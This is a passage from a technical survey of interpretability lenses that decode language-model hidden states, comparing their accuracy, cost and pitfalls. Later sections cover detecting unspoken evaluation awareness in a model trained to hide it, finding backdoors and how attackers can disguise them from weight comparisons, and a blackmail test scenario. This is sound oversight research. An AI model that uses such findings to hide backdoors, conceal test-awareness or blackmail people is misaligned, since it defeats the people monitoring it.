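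The simpler logit lens may be enough in later layers. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave the Italian model Minerva-7B 125 questions with a planted falsehood, such as one that called London the capital of France. The model answered 29 incorrectly. Between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth, the J-lens ranked the true name among its top ten words for 25 of these errors, and the logit lens did so for 21. Only the J-lens found the name in the four cases where the two lenses differed, but four cases are too few to rule out chance ($p = 0.125$).

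Davide and Collovà then removed the direction of the false name from the hidden states in the 25 cases. According to an automatic text check, this restored the truth in 13 cases with the J-lens direction and in 12 with the logit-lens direction. Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools, with little use for interventions. The Minerva result suggests that this view is too pessimistic for the logit lens in late layers. The result also fits the finding that the J-lens and logit-lens directions become similar in those layers.

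### When an average slope equals a fitted slope

Both corrections replace the rest of the network with one matrix per layer, and there is a theorem that says when two natural ways of choosing the matrix coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, applied it to the J-lens. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final states that follow from a hidden state $h$. One can fit a straight-line approximation to $f$ by least squares, which gives the slope

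$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

One can also average the Jacobian of $f$ over all the states. By Stein's identity (1981), the two methods give the same result if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is smooth and does not grow too fast.

The proof uses integration by parts. If $p(h)$ is the density of the hidden states, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh = -\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh = -\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_j}\right].$$

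For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\Sigma^{-1} = W^*.$$

The function $f(x) = x^3$, with slope $3x^2$, illustrates both the identity and its limits. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and the least-squares slope, $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, is also 3. If $x$ is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares line passes through both possible points and has a slope of 1.

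By the identity, averaging the effects of tiny changes gives exactly the regression slope when the hidden states are Gaussian and the final state depends only on $h$. The difference between the J-lens and the tuned lens must therefore come from a failure of these assumptions or from the ways in which the tuned lens is not a least-squares regression. This rules out a simpler explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, although the intuition behind it is helpful. The review argues that regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, while a tiny change is too small to set off further processing, so the Jacobian reflects only what is in the hidden state now.

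There are several possible explanations. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence between word probabilities, so it penalises errors in the final state only as far as they change those probabilities. Its vector $b_\ell$ can supply a likely output whatever the input. It is also trained on the next token alone, whereas the J-lens includes effects on later positions.

The J-lens and the tuned lens also differ in how they treat the rest of the prompt. The final state depends on the hidden states at earlier positions as well as on $h$. If something earlier in the text makes $h$ more likely to represent "Mars" and the output more likely to be "red", a regression on $h$ will attribute the whole association to $h$. The Jacobian holds the other positions at that layer fixed and measures only the effect that passes through $h$. In this sense the J-lens is causal and the tuned lens is correlational, and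 this difference would remain even if all the states were Gaussian.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states are not Gaussian. Hidden states have a few numbers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the Gaussian form of the identity is a weak basis for explaining the lens. In the toy model's colour lookup, for example, if nearly all states have much more of one planet than of the other, a regression will find that Mars goes with red. The average slope will miss this, because hardly any state is near the point where the lookup changes. Yan and colleagues estimated the errors due to non-Gaussian states and to curvature in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both errors shrank towards the output, which Yan and colleagues offer as a reason why the J-lens fails in early layers.

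Measuring slopes where no states lie has a drawback. In the example with −1 and 1, changing the function between the two points could change its slopes at those points without affecting any value that occurs. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) proves a general version for hidden states that lie on a curved surface. If no single direction runs along the surface at almost every point, the function's values at the states the model visits do not constrain the average Jacobian at all. The paper proposes keeping only the part of each Jacobian that follows the surface.

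Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account of what the average selects. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor is the average size of the effect of a small change along $v$. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later positions and across contexts. If a direction raises a word's score in one context and lowers it equally in another, its effects may be large in both, but they average to zero and the lens will not show the direction. In four open models, J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. None of the three factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along $v$, so the lens can pick out a direction that accounts for very little of their variation.

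### Do future positions explain the gain?

The invited review attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its use of future positions. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up later. A lens that counts later outputs should therefore find it more easily. According to the review, the tests in Gurnee and colleagues' appendix confirm this, because versions of the J-lens restricted to one position beat the logit lens only slightly.

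Gurnee and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same tests. They describe the versions, including one for only the present position and one for only future positions, as fairly consistent with one another, and say their qualitative results do not depend on which is used. The review also reports their observation that the one-position version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The recovery score could easily miss this improvement because it gives full credit for a concept found later on.

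Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They fitted lenses on 200 examples and counted the cells in the table of layers and positions where an intermediate concept was among the top ten words:

| Prompts | All positions | Same position only | Later positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six sets | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |
| Two-step facts | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |

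Dropping effects on later positions reduced the number of recovered cells by 9 per cent on average, and dropping effects on the same position reduced it by 20 per cent. The results for two-step facts fit the review's explanation, since effects on later positions alone did as well as the full lens. In arithmetic, later positions added almost nothing. The comparison does not include the logit lens, so it does not show how much each part contributes to the J-lens's gain over it. But the results make it unlikely that later positions are the main reason the J-lens works on every kind of prompt.

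Yan and colleagues also found that most of the total squared size of the Jacobians came from a small share of position pairs. Keeping only the largest 20 per cent of pairs raised the average count from 18.71 to 22.14. Keeping only 1 per cent lowered it to 16.45.

### Cost, replication and choice of lens

The J-lens needs no training, but calculating its matrices takes a lot of computation. A model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about 4 million for 1,000 prompts, though software can run many of them together. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens beat both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts, or about 41,000 passes, and improved only modestly with more. Once the matrices are calculated, each readout needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

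The reviewer's team fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, on four prompts in about an hour with eight H200 processors. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, though the team did not check it closely. Researchers can also download ready-made lenses. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers them for several Qwen models and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters, each fitted on 25 prompts. *jspace-lenses* includes a Qwen2.5-7B lens fitted on 1,000 prompts with an estimate that takes less compute. For each prompt, it uses passes for 32 random mixtures of the model's 3,584 dimensions instead of a separate pass for each dimension. The total is 32,000 passes, slightly fewer than an exact fit would need for ten prompts.

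The most detailed replication is the one in the invited review, on Qwen 3.6 27B. The team used 25 prompts, measured effects on the next-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens, whose hidden states were unusually long. It had to write new test prompts to suit a weaker model. The results were mixed:

- Prompts in several languages replicated for both reading and swapping, and so did misspelt words.
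- Associations scored poorly, but the reviewer counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked high.
- Two-step facts at first seemed to work weakly. On closer inspection, swapping the answer always did better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thinks may reflect mistakes in the experiment or the model's limited ability.

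The reviewer considers the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the claims about reading concepts, but the evidence that two-step reasoning passes through the decoded concept is much weaker on this model than on Claude. The reviewer also advises testing any newly fitted lens on questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model cannot do the intermediate step, a missing concept is not evidence against the lens.

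The tuned lens is the right tool for measuring how early one could predict the answer from the hidden state. Comparing its output with what it produces when $h_\ell$ is replaced by an average state would show how much of the prediction comes from the prompt. The J-lens is better for studying what the model works out on the way, especially between roughly 40 and 60 per cent of the model's depth. The logit lens is a sensible first look at any model, since it needs no fitting, and in the later layers it finds many of the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice, and say they have learned nothing from the tuned lens that they did not learn from the other two.

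## When a list of single words misleads, and what to use instead

A lens can only list tokens from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive. At one point the J-lens shows "black" and "ext", the first tokens of "blackmail" and probably "extortion". On a question that depends on photosynthesis, the closest token it shows is "phot". Someone who knows the prompt will complete these fragments without noticing, but in another prompt "black" could begin "black hole" or "black coffee".

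Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. It found single-token concepts well but did much worse on longer ones. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens did not help. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "hole black" have the same average vector. A swap can also fail because a concept spans several tokens. For example, exchanging the directions for "tch" and "beeth" does not turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven.

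Complete words can mislead too, because a list doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" suggest a fact about spiders, but the reader has to infer the connection. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a separate probe for Python code, which did not use the J-lens directions, hardly responded. The readout did not show that the Python was imaginary. Conversely, sentences in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the list, so a missing word is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

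A specific word may also stand for a whole category. When the model read lists of 80 words from a single category, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after it had read only the first few. If "zebra" turns up in a lens table, the model may be representing animals in general, not zebras specifically.

At some positions and layers, nobody can make sense of the top words. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these readouts are noise, reflect concepts without a single-token name, or show real content that readers fail to recognise. They also have not measured how common such readouts are.

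A 200-token prompt read at 30 layers, with ten words per cell, gives a table of 60,000 entries, so an analyst looking for signs of suspicion may well find "fake" or "test" somewhere by chance. Some words also recur whatever the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The remedy is to choose the words in advance and count how often they appear when the property is absent.

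### Word lists as detectors

Counting words in this way turns a lens into a detector that gives each prompt a score, such as the total probability the lens assigns to words about testing. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random prompt with the property being detected scores higher than a random prompt without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose three prompts with the property score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the property is rare, most of the prompts a detector flags can be false alarms even when its AUC is high.

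Calculating an AUC requires the true label for every prompt. These labels are hard to get for unspoken evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that a prompt is a test but does not say so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that does this, then trained it not to mention the symbol or the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers on the MMLU knowledge test and 14.8 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. When they stated in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset they reported for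 this condition.

Donnelly and colleagues fitted their detectors on the original model, which had not learned what the symbol meant, and applied them to hidden states from before the symbol appeared. For the J-lens, they tried 22 ways of scoring words about evaluation and deployment, at 11 positions, and the best position was just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC there for Anthropic's published word list and for a longer list, scored by subtracting the score for deployment words from the score for evaluation words.

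| Prompts | Published list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The published list did little better than guessing. The extended list's 0.717 is probably too high, because it is the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions. The BBH result is also suspect, because whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median is 0.519 for the published list and 0.657 for the extended list. Other methods also scored low, with a median of 0.661 for the best linear probe and 0.632 for an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

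A word list might still work better on other kinds of test. The symbol mostly followed cues typical of exam questions and was rare on the safety tests, where the original model was more likely to remark on the intent behind a request. Gurnee and colleagues chose their own list for the blackmail scenario, and words such as "fake", "fictional" and "mock" suit an invented story better than a multiple-choice question. A word list therefore needs to be checked separately on each kind of evaluation.

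A detector should also beat methods that don't use the model's internal representations. On BBH, the extended list did worse than checking the first word of the prompt.

Lenses did better at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the original. The most successful method used the J++-lens to decode the main directions in which the weights differed. This variant of the J-lens averages slopes separately over clusters of similar hidden states and gives less weight to clusters with incoherent readouts. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's top ten words included one that named the backdoor.

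But this score is for comparing methods, because calculating it requires knowing the target word. A real auditor would have to spot that word among many lists. An attacker could also hide the backdoor from the comparison of weights by reordering the model's internal units. Comparing hidden states or outputs still worked after the reordering, but failed when training had penalised any trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. No single method withstood both attacks. On backdoors that weren't disguised in these ways, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method.

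For each backdoor, the experiments included a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, comparison with the control showed that an apparent detection, based on words of refusal, was false.

### Lenses for whole phrases

Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens for concepts that take several tokens to write. They listed about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages that each lead up to one of them without using it. For each word $w$, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages to get $\mu_w$. The word's direction at that layer is

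$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages share. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions along which the states vary a lot anyway.

The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, both for reading and for swapping. Exchanging the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method learns from states in which the model is about to say the word, so it has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers it sometimes gives the model's eventual answer. A few words also appeared on many transcripts where they were irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list.

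The oracle lens describes a hidden state in phrases instead of single words. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to turn any phrase into a template direction and another to propose phrases whose directions add up to roughly the hidden state. At the end of an email in the blackmail scenario, the output included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which show how the words relate, unlike a list of single words. For some buggy code, the output named the error the code would cause. The phrases explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, measured after rescaling to even out the directions.

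Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens uses neither a fixed list nor extra models. It works in two stages. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole".

1. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The method gives the model the prompt and this first token, and the model completes it as "black hole". Other tokens on the list give other candidates.
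2. The method puts each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Hidden states from the sentence about Paris, minus their usual average, give the candidate's direction. The method then ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original hidden state.

Gong and colleagues tested the Concept Lens on 2,400 prompts in each of five models. It placed the target in the top ten at some layer for 36.6 per cent of prompts with the J-lens, and for 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, a variant designed to work better in early layers. The template lens did so for 21.7 per cent, mainly because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the targets. When the target was always among the candidates, the Concept Lens with the J-lens placed it in the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of prompts, depending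 on the model, and the template lens for 68 to 81 per cent.

Because the first stage uses the prompt, the model might propose a concept that the prompt suggests but the hidden state does not contain. Gong and colleagues checked this by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing only the hidden state, which shifted the ranking towards the new state's concept. They also replaced one concept with another. With J-lens-based directions, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 16 to 59 per cent of trials, compared with at most 2 per cent for random directions. The rate for the template lens was only 1 to 10 per cent. The template lens had performed much better in Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments, so its lower rate here may partly reflect the models or the way Gong and colleagues rebuilt it.

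### From word lists to text

Patchscopes (2024) was an early way to get a description of a hidden state instead of a list of words. It inserts the hidden state into a prompt that asks for a description, and the model continues the text. This needs little preparation, but Gong and colleagues cite later work showing that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state.

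Natural language autoencoders train for the task. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model turns a hidden state $h$ into a written explanation $z$. A second, shortened copy receives only the text and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises the error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

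where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt state. Before this, both copies practise on summaries written by Claude, because early runs without that step sometimes produced garbled text. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the hidden states.

This objective rewards text that lets the second model rebuild the state, even if some of its statements are false. One explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false statements are usually related to the real subject. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than quotations or names, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can check claims about the input text against the text itself, but can't check claims about what the model suspects in this way.

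For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanations changed in the expected direction. They read the explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged 4 per cent of real coding sessions and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never openly mentioned a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. But in the blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, so the rate is useful for comparing conditions but does not show how often the model suspects a test.

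Activation inversion also produces text from hidden states. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines it as recovering the information in a hidden state as a natural-language sequence. In De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, a model learns to write texts that produce a given direction when the original model reads them. If $v$ is the direction and $h_t(x)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ of text $x$, the score is

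$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Anyone with the original model can check the score by running the text through it. On hidden states from unseen text in Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts averaged a cosine of 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64 attempts, with the average state subtracted. Searching 10 million tokens of existing text reached 0.60.

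A high score does not show which part of the text matters. One prompt implied a war through a telegram, a ration book and letters that stopped coming. The generated text included "She didn't speak of the war after he didn't come back from it", but it also mentioned letters and a drawer, as the prompt had. The reader still has to decide which of these shared elements the direction represents.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared several methods on two prompt sets from Gurnee and colleagues. The table shows how often the unstated concept appeared in at least one of eight generated texts. For the J-lens, it shows how often the concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at each layer read.

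| Method | Associations | Two-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| Generated example texts | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| J-lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% |

The autoencoder's texts were about four times as long as the generated examples, so they were more likely to include the right word by chance. To correct for this, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had another model judge how often the texts named the concept, then subtracted how often it judged them to name a concept from a different prompt. The autoencoder still scored clearly higher on two-step facts, at 70.7 per cent against 51.1 per cent for the generated examples. On associations, the difference between 38.2 and 31.4 per cent was not statistically significant.

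Example texts were as good as the autoencoder's explanations for identifying what a steering vector represents. For 334 vectors with known concepts, a judge choosing among ten concepts picked the right one 95.8 per cent of the time from example texts, 92.8 per cent from autoencoder explanations and 85.3 per cent from a summary of the J-lens's words. However, 6.5 per cent of 512 sparse autoencoder features (directions from a large learned dictionary) did not respond to any of 64 generated texts.

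The computing time these methods need differs by several orders of magnitude. Gong and colleagues report the figures for the three phrase lenses. The figure for the natural language autoencoder is calculated from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' report of a day and a half on 16 processors. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia processors, and the H100 is faster.

| Method | Output | Preparation | Main weakness |
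|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Single tokens | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 prompts | Fragments, no relations |
| Concept Lens | Short phrases | 0.1 A100-hours, given a fitted lens | Misses concepts it does not propose |
| Template lens | Words on a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | Can jump ahead to the answer |
| Oracle lens | Free phrases | About 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer | Leaves most of the state unexplained |
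| Natural language autoencoder | Paragraphs | About 576 H100-hours for the main training stage on a 27-billion-parameter model | Invents details |
| Generated example texts | Passages | Two stages of training on a copy of the model | Reader must infer the shared concept |

Running an autoencoder also takes much more compute than running a J-lens, because it writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state. It is impractical to read every token of a long transcript this way, but a J-lens can do it. It therefore makes sense to scan widely with a lens first, and then apply a method that writes text, such as an autoencoder, to the few positions that look important.

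### A checklist for published readouts

- How many layers, positions and words did the researchers search before they found the example?
- Did they choose the words before looking at the results, and how often do the same words appear on matched prompts without the property?
- If the readout contains fragments, did a method complete them or did the author?
- Does a baseline that uses only the prompt or the model's output do as well?
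- If there is an AUC, does it come from data that played no part in choosing the word list, layer or position?
- If the readout is a written explanation, do its claims recur at neighbouring tokens, and are the checkable ones true?
- Does removing or swapping the concept change the output as predicted, and by more than the same change to an unrelated concept?

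## What decoding intermediate layers has revealed

### Steps on the way to an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changes the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested other kinds of task in the same way:

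| Task | Words in the J-lens | Words swapped in | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night," | fight | light | "coming fight" → "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of 小 (small), asked in Chinese | big, bigger | long, longer | 大 (big) → 长 (long) |
| Choose A or B again, after A had a "sad" result | switch, change | words for repeating | B → A |

In the rhyme, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of that line. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had already selected an ending and was choosing earlier words to fit it. The choice task's prompt named both strategies, repeating and switching. At the prompt's final full stop, only the strategy that suited the result ranked high, based on its median rank across layers from 38 to 79 per cent of the model's depth.

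In a multi-step arithmetic problem, the lens shows intermediate results in the order the model needs them. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers ranks high in the first third of the layers. At the last token, 21 first ranks top at about 71 per cent of the depth, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 only at the end. Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum had a different value, subtracted the average for 21, and added the difference to one layer at a time. The final answer changed to match the new value when they did this at around 71 per cent of the depth, but not earlier or later. The same test on 42 worked at around 79 per cent, and on 49 only in the last few layers.

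Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 then tested how the model uses each number. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70 again, this time from 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the J-lens does not capture.

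### Could the vocabulary produce the effect?

There is a rival explanation for the factual examples, which the invited review of the paper sets out. Suppose the vectors for capitals and countries are related by a common direction $c$:

$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + c, \qquad v_{\text{Beijing}} \approx v_{\text{China}} + c.$$

A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and $c$ from "capital", and add them without identifying France as a separate step. Replacing the France vector with the China vector would still change the answer from Paris to Beijing, because $v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}}$ is about the same as $v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$.

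The earlier comparison of depths is also evidence against this explanation. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the country takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the capital, and the reviewer notes that the country swap is much more effective in the middle layers. The reviewer considers this enough to reject the explanation for Claude. It remains possible for Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer worked at least as well.

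The arithmetic swaps are stronger evidence. When 63 replaced 21, the model answered 133, which requires it to double the new number. If numbers simply lay along a line in the vocabulary, that swap would have added 42 to the answer and given 91. Replacing 42 with 63 gave 70, which fits the straight-line explanation because the swap adds 21. The choice task is also difficult to explain through the vocabulary, since "switch" has no obvious relation to the letter B.

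Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-lens finds the part of a concept's representation that affects the model's answer. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over other prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part produced the expected new answer in 61 per cent of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the swap from altering the J-lens part in later layers.

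How often a swap works depends heavily on the subject. In one experiment, the same swap was used whatever the question was. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. These swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match the vectors for the number words. Across all four categories, which also included months and animals, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved a concept that was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

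### English and Latin script on the way to other languages

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models, using non-English prompts with a single correct next word. In the middle layers, the English version of that word was more probable than the version in the prompt's language, which became the more probable of the two only towards the last layers. However, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2025 that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese in their intermediate layers, depending on the language they are about to produce.

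The Chinese antonym prompt provides a causal test, since changing the English words changed the Chinese answer. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which suggests that the model represents the output language separately from the meaning. But the reviewer notes that such readouts could unfairly favor English. A token's logit is the product of its vector's length, the state's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a state of length 10 makes the same angle, with a cosine of 0.5, with the vectors for "big" and 大. If those vectors have lengths 1.2 and 1.0, their logits are 6 and 5, so "big" will look 2.7 times as likely even though the angles are equal.

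The swap doesn't remove this doubt entirely. If the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap, and so do those for "long" and 长, then exchanging the English vectors also partly exchanges the Chinese ones. Correcting for vector length and comparing the result with a swap of the Chinese words at the same layers would help test this. The reviewer still thinks Claude probably represents things in English by default, but expects Chinese models to use a mixture.

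A model can also spell a word in Latin letters in its intermediate layers before writing it in another script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-13B the Malayalam word for "tiger" and asked for it in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared. To measure how common this is, they tested 130 Malayalam words on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the output steps at which the lens's top prediction in the last ten layers was a Latin-letter piece with a probability above 0.1. Latin pieces appeared for all five target scripts (Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek).

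How a model splits text into tokens also affects this result. Llama-2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, but Llama-3 breaks the characters into pieces that are unreadable on their own. In Llama-3, the lens can therefore show a syllable legibly in Latin letters but only fragments of it in Devanagari. The Llama-2 example does not have this problem, so it is more convincing, though it is only one word.

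Gurgurov and colleagues also changed the output script by copying the outputs of five late attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. When they did this throughout the answer, the model always switched to Devanagari. In the opposite direction, many heads each had a small effect. This is good evidence that a few components can switch the output to a non-Latin script. It doesn't show whether the model needs the Latin spelling as a step towards the Devanagari one. Testing that would require removing the Latin pieces and checking whether the word still comes out right.

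A vocabulary with many Chinese tokens can make more of a model's intermediate representations readable, because a single Chinese token may hold a whole phrase. The reviewer's team noticed this when they ran the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, which is a clue that the text is a song or poem. At the break, the lens showed tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"), and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". The team calls these meta-tokens because they seem to describe what the model is doing, in this case working out how to interpret a sentence, rather than what the text is about.

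The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and unclear tweets, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They became rarer when the researchers added clarifying text. Steering against them made the model worse at identifying the context of an ambiguous sentence. However, these results are preliminary. The tokens were also fairly common in ordinary chat, the published example completions were hand-picked, and steering can damage a model's answers in many ways. The tokens could be a sign of confusion without helping to resolve it.

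### Correct answers that do not reach the output

In the examples so far, the model used the information that the lens decoded. Hidden states can also contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, as with the true names that Davide and Collovà recovered from Minerva-7B. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this explains why language models miscount letters.

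They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

Linear probes did much better. They read the hidden state at the last token of the word and recovered the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers, even for words not in their training data. They were also accurate when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was consistently below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information did not reach that position.

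Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to find where the errors arose. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This gap widened sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 9 points of it to attention in the final layer and 8 to the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for about 7.5 points and attention for almost none. They conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer.

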